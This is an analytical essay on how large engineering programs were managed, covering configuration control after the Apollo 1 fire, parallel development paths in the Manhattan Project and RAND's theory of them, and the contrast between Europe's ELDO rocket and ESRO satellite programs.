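On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were inside spacecraft 012, rehearsing a countdown. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. A fire broke out and killed all three.

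The inner hatch opened inward, and nobody could move it once the pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by about a quarter of a pound per square inch. The fourth volume of *The Apollo Spacecraft* (Ertel, Newkirk and Brooks, 1978) reports an estimate that the cabin had reached at least 29 pounds per square inch when it burst. That is about 14 more than outside, or 2,000 pounds on every square foot of the hatch. Workers pried out the last hatch five and a half minutes after the alarm, according to *Tragedy and Recovery*, a chapter of *Chariots for Apollo*.

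#### The state of the records

NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board, which investigated the Apollo 1 fire, found that 113 significant engineering orders had not been carried out when NASA took delivery of the spacecraft, and that North American had issued 623 more after delivery. Of these, 22 were so recent that they were missing from the configuration records on the day of the fire.

The Apollo 204 Review Board panel that reconstructed the spacecraft's condition counted 80 orders outstanding at the time of the test. Twenty were due after the test and four did not affect the configuration. Nobody had defined how the other 56 related to the test. The panel also counted 384 open notes on removed or temporary parts, and the test accounted for only 125 of them.

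One of the missing orders, issued on 20 January by North American's plant in Downey, California, required its staff to inspect the foam in parts of the cabin and coat it with silicone rubber to meet flammability rules. A week later the order was not in the spacecraft's record in Florida, and nobody had done the work. The cabin also held items that no inspector had recorded, including two foam pads and several packages of paper checklists.

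The test procedure, like the hardware, was still changing. Late on the afternoon before the test, NASA revised 209 of the procedure's 275 pages. Fewer than a quarter of the steps had changed, but the people running the test had no time to become properly familiar with the changes. The panel could find no explicit description of how the spacecraft should have been configured for the test, and had to infer it from engineering orders and the test procedure.

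#### How much the lapses mattered

These lapses probably did not start the fire. The investigators never confirmed the ignition source, but they thought an electrical arc near the cabin floor was most likely. They found no evidence linking it to known faults or unfinished work. The panel listed the uncoated foam and the unrecorded pads because they may have helped the fire spread.

The worst dangers were in the approved design and test plan. Even a spacecraft that matched its drawings exactly would have had combustible material close to wiring and a hatch that could not open under pressure. NASA had tested its materials in oxygen at about 5 pounds per square inch, the cabin pressure in space, but some of the main fuels burned about twice as fast at the pressure on the pad. NASA's standard for choosing materials was also stricter than North American's, but nobody had written it into the contract.

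The test conditions had also changed. On 31 October 1966 managers decided to run this rehearsal with the crew aboard, the hatch closed and the cabin full of oxygen. The investigators called that a significant change in test philosophy, yet none of the organizations involved classified the test as hazardous. Earlier tests in an altitude chamber may have misled them, because the spacecraft had spent two and a half times as long in high-pressure oxygen there and nothing had gone wrong.

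Lichtgarn writes that the investigators found no flaw in Apollo's basic management organization. But the board blamed insufficient responses to changing requirements on problems in program management and in relations among the centers and with the contractor. The two judgments are compatible if the rules were sound and people followed them poorly. Better discipline alone would not have saved the crew, because change control only checks a spacecraft against its baseline, and this baseline was dangerous.

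### Low's board

When George Low took over the spacecraft program in Houston in April 1967, the spacecraft needed many changes to make it safe. He put them all under a Configuration Control Board and its supporting panels. Low started from the premise that any change is undesirable, because it voids "all previous test and flight experience" and may have effects that the first analysis misses.

Low's chapter in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives examples of such effects from the rebuilding. His engineers invented an insulating coating that would not burn, but it absorbed moisture and began to conduct electricity, so they had to invent another. They also replaced the nylon outer layer of the pressure suits with glass cloth. The cloth wore away and shed particles that contaminated the cabin and made the astronauts itch, so it needed a coating too.

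The panels dealt with minor hardware changes early in development, and with crew procedures and computer programs. The board took the more significant hardware changes and every hardware change after delivery, along with any procedure or program that could affect a schedule or a mission. It met on Fridays at noon, often until well into the night. These are its figures for June 1967 to July 1969:

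| | Number | Share or average |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 90 | – |
| Changes considered | 1,697 | About 19 a meeting |
| Approved | 1,341 | 79 percent |
| Rejected | 356 | 21 percent |

Low disliked changes but approved most of those that reached the board. He explains that engineers reviewed proposals first and brought forward only those they judged mandatory for flight safety. The 21 percent he refused therefore excludes proposals rejected in those earlier reviews.

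Each time the board refused a change, it avoided some risk. If one in a hundred of the changes it approved had introduced an unforeseen fault, the program would have gained 13 new faults.

#### Who decided

The board brought together people who would otherwise have argued by memo. Low's two deputies sat on it, as did the Houston heads of engineering, flight operations and the astronaut office, and members for flight safety, medicine and science. Dale Myers represented North American and Joseph Gavin represented Grumman, so the companies that would have to make a change heard the case for it and could object in the meeting.

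Low chaired the board and made every decision himself, without a vote. He usually decided at once and explained the decision in front of the people who liked it least. When he doubted his judgment, he went to Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston center. Because Low was responsible for the whole spacecraft, while each of the other members represented one part of the work, he could weigh an astronaut's request against a delay at the factory.

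The arrangement relied heavily on Low. When he later reviewed the results of all 90 meetings, he found "few, if any" decisions that he would make differently. He was judging his own work after a successful landing, so this is weak evidence that a different chairman would have done as well.

#### A hatch and a pen

The new hatch was one of the largest changes. The old one was easy to build because cabin pressure pushed it shut and helped seal it. A hatch that opened outward had to hold against that pressure, so it needed a stronger structure and complicated latches, and it weighed more. Removing the old hatches took at least 40 to 70 seconds under ideal conditions, depending on whether the crew or the workers outside did it. North American expected the new one to open in five seconds.

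The main spacecraft came down under parachutes, which now had to carry the extra weight. Low's engineers redesigned them and gained a margin of 1,000 pounds, which made the other changes to that spacecraft easier and cheaper. To bring out effects like this one, the board asked whether each change was necessary, what it would do to other parts, computer programs, the astronauts and the ground stations, how much it would cost and weigh, and how long it would take.

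Low reports that the board reviewed a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen in the same technical detail. He doesn't say what the plastic was for, but there were reasons to review even small items. Anything in the cabin could burn, and a year earlier people had been leaving plastic bags and foam pads in a spacecraft without recording them. Loose objects also drift in weightlessness. Johnson writes that the most likely cause of the failure of Ranger 3, an unmanned Moon probe, was a floating metal particle that shorted two adjacent wires.

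#### Leaving faults alone

Low's premise sometimes led managers to keep hardware they knew was imperfect. In April 1967 inspectors reported serious discrepancies after checking about 5 percent of the wiring in spacecraft 101, which was to carry the first Apollo crew. Even careful replacement could have damaged nearby wires, so NASA and North American decided to fly the wiring largely as it was, with protective wrapping on one bundle. When Aleck Bond, on behalf of Houston's materials review board, asked Low to explain the decision, Low reminded him that the board could only make recommendations. Low then had his own board assess every deviation.

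The engineers handled a fault on Apollo 10 similarly. In lunar orbit, the temperature of one of the fuel cells that generated the spacecraft's electricity began to swing and set off an alarm. Engineers at NASA, North American and the cell's maker analyzed the system, then ran a complete fuel cell to check their results. They found that a small disturbance could start the swings when the electrical load was high and the temperature low, and that the swings would never grow larger than those on Apollo 10. NASA gave the crews a procedure to stop them. Low says the work took weeks, while a research project might have taken a year or more.

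### Tighter checks on the hardware

Low's board decided which changes were allowed. NASA also needed to know the condition of each spacecraft, and until then it had relied heavily on North American for that information. When the company shipped spacecraft 012, its list of unfinished items was incomplete, and a later version was much longer.

*Apollo Experience Report* (Brendle and York, 1974) describes the reviews that NASA introduced before it accepted spacecraft 101. Previously, the contractor reported on the spacecraft and chose the agenda. In the new reviews, NASA's staff examined the data themselves and decided which problems went to the review board.

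Each spacecraft went through four reviews. The first came after manufacturing was complete but before anyone switched on the power for testing, and mainly established the configuration. The second came before engineers tested the systems together, the third before the spacecraft left the factory, and the last in Florida before the launch countdown. A team for each system, including the NASA engineer in charge of it and a quality specialist, spent three days on the records. The contractor then had three days to answer the problems the teams found, and the review board usually met the day after. Both sides signed statements that the system was ready for the next stage, with every known exception listed.

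Changes kept coming despite these reviews. In August 1968 Phillips warned that the number of changes under way at the Florida launch center jeopardized key program objectives, according to Ertel and colleagues. He began a weekly review of every change that added to the normal work there. Low and the launch center's managers agreed that after a spacecraft arrived, they would accept only changes that were needed for safety or mission success, or that would speed up preparations. They also agreed to list separately any factory work being moved to Florida. Phillips had complained about such transfers at North American three years earlier.

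Apollo 7 flew that October, almost 21 months after the fire, and met all its objectives. By then NASA had also rewired the spacecraft, removed much of the combustible material and done much more testing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from controlling changes.

### When to freeze a design

A rule against changes makes sense only if the design is worth keeping. Low's premise holds when a change could invalidate years of test results, as it could by 1967. Early in a project, engineers have few results and learn by changing the design. *Chariots for Apollo* says the lunar module's configuration was settled near the end of 1964, about two years after NASA chose Grumman to build it. If NASA had frozen the lander in 1963, the board would have spent its time approving changes to a design that nobody expected to fly.

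Freezing a design late also disrupts manufacturing. North American's factory could not plan its work while engineers kept reissuing drawings, and the company changed its manufacturing plan for the S-II five times in the three months before the Phillips review. Formal control, however, slows urgent repairs. Phillips wanted the company to follow its procedures, but he also asked for a faster route for problems that were holding up the program, with a later check that the repair met the normal requirements.

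A design freeze does the most harm when the frozen design is wrong, because people who want a change have to prove their case while the existing design needs no further defense. The argument against adding nitrogen to the cabin air was reasonable for flight, but it did not justify filling the cabin with high-pressure oxygen on the ground. Adding nitrogen would have required more equipment to control the mixture, and that equipment could fail in flight and endanger the crew. The investigators of the fire repeated this argument.

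The eventual solution kept pure oxygen as the spacecraft's atmosphere in space. Faget proposed launching with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen, then changing slowly to pure oxygen in orbit, where the pressure was lower.

Designers can make a wrong baseline easier to correct by leaving some slack in it. The main spacecraft had its 1,000 pounds of spare weight once engineers had redesigned the parachutes. They found no such margin for the lander and had to remove weight ounce by ounce to make room for each change, which Low describes as difficult, lengthy and expensive.

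## Pursuing several approaches at once

Configuration control protects a design that engineers have already chosen. In 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project had not chosen one, because they did not know which way of making bomb material would work or how much of it a bomb would need. They relied on parallel approaches, which means pursuing two or more solutions to the same task at once because nobody can tell which will work.

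On 5 October 1942, less than three weeks after taking over the Manhattan Project, Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed for one bomb was. He expected a margin of error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him the estimate was right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from ten to a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who had to be ready for "anywhere between ten and a thousand guests". Lenfle, who studied the project as the classic case of parallel approaches, quotes the story to show why Groves could not plan his plants in the ordinary way.

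### Making the bomb material

Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb can use. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is only slightly heavier, so separating the two is extremely hard. By 1941 scientists had identified seven methods of doing it. Plutonium avoided this problem, since a reactor makes it from uranium-238 and chemists can then extract it because it is a different element. But nobody had built a plant to do this, and when construction began the Chicago laboratory was still studying twelve chemical extraction processes.

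In the spring of 1942, five methods of making bomb material were still under consideration. Each would cost about $100 million, according to the economist F. M. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Conant wrote to Bush that all five looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might put some six months or a year behind the others. Dropping some at that point might therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

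Scherer writes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favored methods for enriching uranium were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier atoms move outward. The project could not make the centrifuge work and canceled it in November 1942, though it later became the preferred method for poorer countries that wanted to enrich uranium.

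The committee that canceled the centrifuge also skipped pilot plants for the other methods, though a company would normally correct a small plant's faults before paying for a large one. Groves later wrote that he had assumed success "long before there was any real basis for the assumption". Du Pont did build a small plutonium reactor, X-10, at Oak Ridge, but it designed the full-scale plant without waiting for the results.

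### How rival plants became one process

By the spring of 1944 the strategy seemed to be failing. Neither uranium plant had reached the enrichment it needed. K-25 pushed uranium gas through the porous barrier that had given Groves so much trouble. Y-12 used magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, so the lighter atoms curved more tightly and landed in a different place. The project had treated the two as competitors.

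Outside the project, the physicist Philip Abelson was working for the Navy on a third method, thermal diffusion. A liquid uranium compound sits between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter atoms tend to gather near the hot wall. The Manhattan Project had rejected this method at the outset as less promising. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that it could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants, rather than produce bomb material by itself.

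Groves appointed a committee to study Abelson's work and hired the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson to build a plant, S-50, beside K-25 so that it could share K-25's power station. He gave the firm 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. S-50 began production in early 1945. At first S-50 and K-25, which started up in January, each fed Y-12 directly. In February the committee in charge of production worked out that the best order in which to use the plants was S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. K-25's performance in April confirmed this.

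| Plant | Method | Role in early 1944 | Role from spring 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | None | First step |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | Competitor of Y-12 | Second step |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic | Competitor of K-25 | Last step |

In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. If an earlier plant raises that to 14 and feeds its output into Y-12, Y-12 can collect roughly twice as much uranium-235 from the same amount of uranium with the same machines.

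Lenfle's main finding is that the Manhattan Project's managers combined methods that had been competing, added one that they had earlier rejected, and moved people from one approach to another as priorities changed. Economists had usually described parallel approaches as a race in which managers start several solutions and later pick a winner. Lenfle thinks that combining the enrichment plants very probably saved the uranium route to the bomb. Nobody can test that, but each plant had been falling short on its own, and the project had a uranium bomb by August 1945.

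The enrichment plants could be combined because each took in uranium and put out uranium with more uranium-235 in it, so engineers could change the order of the plants without redesigning them. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be combined this way, and the project had to carry both through to the end.

### The backup bomb design

Los Alamos worked on three weapon designs from the start. The gun design had priority because it drew on long experience with artillery and seemed likely to work with either uranium or plutonium. A small group studied implosion as a backup, and a still smaller one studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

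In April 1944, Los Alamos tested plutonium from the X-10 reactor and found that it emitted stray neutrons at five times the rate of earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron. Further measurements until July confirmed the excess, which ruled out the plutonium gun. At that point, the project didn't have enough uranium for its uranium design and had no design for its plutonium.

Oppenheimer could reorganize the laboratory around implosion within weeks because a group had been working on it for more than a year, and the mathematician John von Neumann had made important suggestions in the fall of 1943. On 18 July 1944 Oppenheimer told Groves that work on purifying plutonium for the gun would stop at once, but in a way that let the laboratory resume it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. He wanted this option because he thought his staff might have misread the measurements.

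If Oppenheimer had chosen a single design in 1943, he would have chosen the gun, based on the best evidence he had. The decisive fact about the gun emerged only after a year of work, from the small reactor that Du Pont had built alongside the main plant.

### Why early estimates are a poor guide

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, developed a general theory of when to pursue several approaches at once. They started from the observation that people predicted the results of new projects badly. Marshall and Meckling's *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962) compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 aircraft and missiles. Adjusted for inflation and smaller production runs, the latest estimate averaged 2.4 or 3.2 times the earliest, depending on who made the adjustments. For cargo and tanker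 aircraft, which used familiar technology, the ratio was only 1.2. Ten of the systems entered service an average of two years late.

The errors in the estimates varied widely. In one of the two sets of adjusted figures, the ratios for missiles ran from 0.8 to 7.1, so an early comparison of two missiles could easily put them in the wrong order. Consistent optimism would not have mattered much for choosing between designs, because if every estimate were too low by the same factor, the design that looked cheapest would still be the cheapest.

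Designs also changed during development. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, found that four of six fighter planes ended up with different engines from those originally planned. Only three of 24 weapon systems kept their first choice of engine.

Klein argued that managers could reduce this uncertainty because early work is cheap and teaches a lot. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million, though serious problems could still turn up after $150 million had been spent. By the time a company had spent a third to a half of the total, it could usually tell which engines would be good. He compared the task to solving a crime, where the detective has to eliminate suspects quickly and efficiently. The chemical company DuPont had worked this way in 1934, when it made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five into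 further experiments.

Klein and Meckling (1958), in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions*, stated the general rule that managers should start on a course that suits a wide range of final products and narrow the choice as development proceeds. Lenfle describes the two characters they invented to illustrate it. Mr. Optimizer looks for the best design at the outset, while Mr. Skeptic commits money in stages and reviews what he knows before each one. The economist Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that pursuing several approaches was most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance was large, there was real doubt about which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

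Scherer, who was then studying weapons programs at Harvard, disagreed in a comment printed with Klein's essay. He guessed that less than 30 percent of the overruns in time and cost came from technical difficulties that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. He attributed the rest to causes that a second design would not fix, such as companies overselling their proposals and officials changing their minds. Klein replied that surprises usually look avoidable in retrospect. As Scherer acknowledged, neither man had enough published cases to settle the matter.

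Scherer also pointed out that early tests may show whether a device can work at all, but uncertainty about its reliability often lasts until development is nearly over. The plutonium gun supports this point. This gives managers a reason to keep the backup longer, since a cut based on early tests might remove the approach they will need.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each approach has a 0.4 chance of success, and each would fail for reasons unrelated to the others. Two approaches both fail with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64. For n approaches the chance is:

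1 − 0.6ⁿ

Now suppose there is also a 0.25 chance of a shared flaw that would sink every approach. To keep each approach's overall chance at 0.4, its chance when there is no shared flaw has to be 0.4 / 0.75, or about 0.533. The chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is then:

0.75 × (1 − 0.467ⁿ)

| Approaches | Unrelated failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
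| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Very many | Close to 1 | Never above 0.75 |

If the approaches fail independently, the fourth raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 9 percentage points. If they might share a flaw, it adds only 4, and the chance cannot exceed 0.75 however many approaches are added, because the flaw would defeat them all. The Manhattan Project's uranium plants faced a similar risk. If a bomb had needed ten times as much material as the scientists estimated, all the plants would have fallen short.

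#### Cost and time

Nelson's 1961 version of the theory, which Scherer reworks, adds money and time. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter and builds all its prototypes at the same time. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 chance of proving to be the better type, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is the worse type, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, choosing the better type if it has one.

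With two prototypes, the chance of having at least one of the better type is 0.64, so the expected cost in millions is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million. The same calculation gives the other rows for prototypes built at once:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
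| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype saves time and money, because it often spares the Air Force the expense of finishing a poor design. The third saves time but adds cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, developing three prototypes at once is the best plan in the table.

Scherer added the last row. If the Air Force builds one prototype at a time and stops when it finds the better type, it pays for a third only if the first two both prove to be the worse type, a 36 percent chance. This saves $10.4 million compared with building three at once but takes 19 months longer, so building them together makes sense only if finishing a month sooner is worth more than about $540,000. It plainly was in wartime, but many research projects have no such urgency.

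At a meeting in the early 1960s, Schriever insisted to Scherer and others that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Nelson's figures support this for the second prototype but not for the third.

The time saving also stops being free if the prototypes can share a flaw. With a 0.25 chance that a shared flaw makes both the worse type, two prototypes cost $90.7 million on average, slightly more than one, but still save more than five months.

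Managers can also mix the two plans. Scherer worked out the best schedule for experiments that each had a 1 percent chance of success. Splitting them into two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, because success in the first round made the second unnecessary. Adding a third or fourth round made little further difference.

### A second missile and second contractors

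Schriever's intercontinental missile program hedged in the same way. Convair's Atlas had a long head start, but in 1955 the Air Force also hired the Martin Company to develop a second missile, Titan. It also hired second contractors for major parts such as engines and guidance, so that trouble at one company would not stop the whole program. Lenfle and Christoph Loch, in a paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, group the first ballistic missiles with the Manhattan Project as programs that combined parallel trials with trial and error.

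Titan was worth having as insurance because its design differed from that of Atlas. Atlas lit all its engines on the ground, partly because engineers were not sure that a large engine would start at high altitude. Titan had a separate second stage that had to start at high altitude. But both missiles had to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere, so Titan would not have helped if nobody could build a nose cone that survived the heat. The Air Force eventually deployed both missiles, so it never made the final choice between them that the RAND theory assumes.

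### What the strategy demands

Pursuing several approaches at once first requires money, but it also requires skilled people, who can be even scarcer. When one method was good and another promising, Groves's rule was to "build both", and he had nearly unlimited wartime funds to do it. Scherer warned in 1962 that a program might do better to put its best engineers on one approach than to spread them over several. To avoid spreading its people too thin, Los Alamos kept the implosion group small until it needed a large one, which worked only because Oppenheimer could move people quickly from one design to another.

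Somebody also has to be able to compare the approaches and act on what they find. Lenfle considers a single powerful management indispensable, and names Groves and Oppenheimer as two of the few people who could see the whole effort. Schriever had the engineers of Ramo-Wooldridge, who could judge both missiles and were not building either. But Scherer had seen programs break down because engineers produced alternatives faster than managers could evaluate them.

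Approaches are much easier to compare when they share a common measure. Groves could compare uranium plants by how much uranium each produced and how enriched it was, so he did not have to settle an argument about what counted as success. Choosing between a faster fighter plane and a more reliable one is harder, because the answer depends on how much speed and reliability are each worth.

Finally, the approaches have to be truly different, which a single organization may have trouble ensuring. Scherer notes that an organization running many trials may favor certain broad technical ideas, so that its trials tend to succeed or fail together. Groves's project had rejected thermal diffusion, but he could add it in 1944 because the Navy, which he did not control, had kept paying for Abelson's work.

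## Did the management cause the success?

The Manhattan Project, Polaris and Apollo all reached their goals, so we can't tell from them alone whether good management was the reason. A fair test also needs programs that failed, preferably ones with similar technical problems but different management. European governments created something close to this comparison in 1964, when they officially set up two space organizations, one to build a rocket and one to build scientific satellites, and gave them very different powers.

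### Europe's rocket

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) developed Europa I, the rocket that failed for the fourth time in July 1969. Europa's first stage was Blue Streak, a missile Britain no longer needed once it had decided to use American missile technology. Johnson writes that the British wanted to salvage their investment and hoped that sharing the rocket would help them into the Common Market. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, call the missile technically obsolete. They also recall that in 1984 Erik Quistgaard, then head of the European Space Agency, described ELDO as "a child of non-technical parentage".

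France built the second stage and Germany the third. Italy made the test satellite, Belgium a guidance station and the Netherlands the equipment for receiving flight data, while Australia provided the launch range. Each government managed its own share of the work. ELDO's central staff, the secretariat, had what Krige and Russo call "very restricted powers of technical and financial control". It couldn't award contracts, so it could only try to coordinate the companies in each country.

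Blue Streak flew fairly well by itself. On its first flight, in June 1964, fuel sloshed in the emptying tanks, and the rocket cartwheeled and cut out six seconds early. The next two flights went smoothly. The French and German engines also did well in ground tests. But every flight that joined stages failed, and Johnson attributes all but one of these failures to interfaces. On one flight, the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other during separation.

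Within a year of ELDO's official start, its secretariat and the governments had recognized that they needed to do something about interfaces, and they formed an Industrial Integrating Group. The group could not overcome the poor communication between seven governments and their contractors. NASA's interface panels worked because they could send a disagreement to somebody with the power to settle it, whereas ELDO had nobody with that power.

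ELDO also struggled to choose between designs. In January 1965 France proposed abandoning the first rocket's upper stages and going straight to a more powerful rocket that could launch communications satellites. A working group found that this would leave several countries with little to do for three to five years. Most of its members preferred to drop the French second stage, which would save about $50 million, but the French members refused. Any choice also decided which countries would lose work, so technical arguments could not settle it. Webb had faced a similar dispute over the route to the Moon, but he could let his engineers debate it and then defend their choice to the President.

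Meanwhile, costs rose. In 1961 the governments expected the first rocket to take five years and cost $196 million. By the end of 1965 they had raised the cost estimate to $335 million. In 1966 they agreed on a ceiling of $626 million for a larger program, and two years later the secretariat estimated that the program would need $720 million. ELDO closed in 1973 without having put a satellite into orbit.

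### Europe's satellites

The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) worked under many of the same governments, including those of Britain, France, Belgium and Italy, and did much better. *The transformation of ESRO into ESA* compares its satellites and small research rockets favorably with similar work elsewhere, but says that by 1968 many scientists and governments were dissatisfied with the organization.

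ESRO also divided its work among countries. In *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994), Krige explains that scientists built the instruments at their own institutes, with money from their own governments. Member states also expected "just return", under which a country paying a tenth of the budget should receive about a tenth of the value of the technically interesting contracts. Denmark and Spain got much less than their share, and both threatened to leave.

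The difference was that ESRO placed the contracts itself. Its engineers coordinated the teams that built the instruments and supervised their installation in the spacecraft. When bids were roughly equal, ESRO could favor the group of companies that best evened out the national shares. This let the agency satisfy its members without having each government manage a separate piece of the satellite.

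ESRO also learned directly from NASA. Johnson reports that when ESRO began working with NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the American project manager asked his European counterpart in his first letter to start immediately on the interface between the satellite and its American rocket. ELDO, by contrast, adopted American methods haphazardly, and its secretariat lacked the authority to apply them consistently.

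#### What else differed

ESRO had the easier task. It could launch its satellites on American rockets, whereas ELDO had to build its own rocket. A satellite has to survive the launch and work without repair, but its builders don't have to make three large stages light, burn and separate in sequence. ESRO also gave up its most ambitious project, the Large Astronomical Satellite, after the costs rose and the budget shrank. ELDO had designed its first rocket partly to launch that satellite. ESRO's record looks better partly because it cancelled its hardest project.

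Money doesn't explain the gap between ESRO and ELDO, since ESRO's ceiling for its first eight years was about $306 million, roughly half the ceiling that ELDO's members agreed in 1966. Stable purpose may explain more of it. ELDO first aimed to put a ton into low orbit, but within a few years its members wanted to reach the much higher orbit that communications satellites use. Britain lost its main political reason for taking part when France vetoed its entry to the Common Market in 1963, but it was still committed to paying almost 40 percent of the original budget. By 1966 it was threatening to withdraw.

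These differences make ELDO a poor match for Apollo, which had a presidential directive, a rival and funding from a single government. They also help explain why ELDO's secretariat was so weak. Governments that disagreed about what the rocket was for had little reason to let the secretariat decide how to build it. ELDO therefore had both weak management and weak political support, and nobody can say how much of the failure each caused.

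In 1966 the governments agreed that the secretariat should have more control over the program and deal with the companies directly, but the failures continued. This counts against the idea that authority alone would have saved Europa, although the change came after the design and division of work were fixed. The members also kept acting as before. When the secretariat simplified the test satellite in 1968 to cut costs, Italy demanded equivalent work in another program. At the last launch, of an improved version called Europa 2, a guidance instrument failed, according to *Europa 2*, a page from the French space agency CNES.

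### Ariane and the return of the problem

The European Space Agency (ESA), set up in 1975, combined the work of ELDO and ESRO. Its rocket, Ariane, allows a second comparison, between two European rockets. According to Barensky's *The Europa syndrome* (2006), France paid two-thirds of Ariane's original development cost and the other countries let CNES lead the work. Ariane flew on schedule and within budget, and after four generations it had earned European industry more than four times the initial investment.

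When governments approved the next rocket, Ariane 5, in 1987, they wanted a larger share of it and spread the industrial roles more widely. Its first flight failed in 1996. In December 2002 a more powerful version failed because of a fault in its main engine's nozzle. A Swedish company had made the nozzle for a German subcontractor of a French company. The French company took its orders from the firm that sold the launches, while two space agencies and an industrial architect supplied the technical specifications. Barensky reports that the investigation blamed these layers of delegated responsibility.

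This sequence is better evidence for the claim than the contrast between ELDO and NASA, because the countries and many of the companies stayed the same while the organization changed. But unlike Europa's engineers, Ariane's could learn from a decade of other people's mistakes and take the design of their first stage from a planned successor to Europa. Barensky, a journalist and space consultant, also chose his examples for an article arguing for clearer leadership.

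Johnson finds a similar sequence in the United States, where organizations suffered failures, adopted stricter methods and then did better. One example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built unmanned probes. According to the summary of Johnson's book in NASA's *ASK Bookshelf*, the laboratory learned from its mistakes on two early series of Moon probes, Ranger and Surveyor, to strengthen project management, control changes better and freeze the design in stages. Its later Mariner program was highly successful.

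Such sequences are hard to interpret because organizations usually reform when their results are at their worst. Suppose each launch has an even chance of success, and managers reform the program after three failures in a row. Even if the reform is useless, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of the next three launches will succeed, and people will probably credit the reform. Engineers also learn from each failure, with or without a reform. The American sequences are still some evidence that the management helped, because several organizations arrived at similar methods after similar trouble, but part of the improvement would have come anyway.

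#### The Soviet Moon rocket

The Soviet Union also tried to land a man on the Moon. Its N-1 rocket, which Seamans compares with the Saturn V, flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time. Several design bureaus had pursued competing lunar projects, and two leading designers, Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, had quarreled over which propellants to use. But the failures are weak evidence that the program needed a manager like James Webb, because two other facts could each explain them without the rivalry. The government approved a landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and the engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground before flying it. The Soviet case therefore adds little evidence to the European one.

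### Strong offices that still had trouble

The claim would be weaker if programs with strong offices often failed too. Among the programs that developed these methods, Schriever's Atlas is the clearest example of such failure. The missile often failed in flight tests even though Schriever had the authority of the Gillette Procedures, able engineers and ample money. Defenders of the claim can reply that the missiles became reliable once the program formally controlled changes. If so, a powerful head and concentrated talent alone were not enough.

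Authority can also prolong a bad decision. In 1961 Defense Secretary McNamara ordered the Air Force and the Navy to develop one aircraft, the F-111, for two different jobs, and he had enough power to impose the compromise on both services. The Navy's version was too heavy for aircraft carriers, and work on it ended in 1968 without supplying the Navy with a fighter. The Air Force flew its own version for decades. Under a weaker Secretary, the two services would probably have split the project earlier.

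The Space Shuttle is harder to dismiss as a counterexample, because it was NASA's next large human spaceflight program after Apollo and also used program offices, formal reviews and change boards. NASA planned dozens of flights a year but never flew more than nine. Two of the five orbiters were destroyed in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing fourteen astronauts. Investigators of both accidents blamed NASA's management as well as the hardware.

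Those findings suggest that the methods had decayed. They also point to a problem with the claim itself, because if people call a program well managed whenever it works and look for management faults whenever it fails, no result can count against the claim. A fair test would judge the management before anyone knew the outcome. The Phillips review of North American comes closer to this than most of the evidence, since Phillips recorded his criticisms more than a year before the 1967 fire. But the lapses he found probably did not start the fire, so the review only partly supports the claim.

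### The trouble with studying successes

People who study only successful programs learn how common a feature is among successes, but they also need to know how common it is among failures. The invented figures below show why.

Suppose 90 percent of successful programs had a strong central office, and 80 percent of failed ones did too. Before anyone knows how a new program is organized, its chance of success is 50 percent. If it turns out to have a strong office, the chance becomes:

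0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

Although 90 percent of successful programs had a strong office, finding one in a program raises its estimated chance of success by only three percentage points. Without one, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33 percent. The table keeps the 90 percent figure fixed and varies the share of failed programs that had a strong office.

| Failed programs with a strong office | Chance of success with one | Chance of success without one |
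|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 53 percent | 33 percent |
| 45 percent | 67 percent | 15 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 10 percent |

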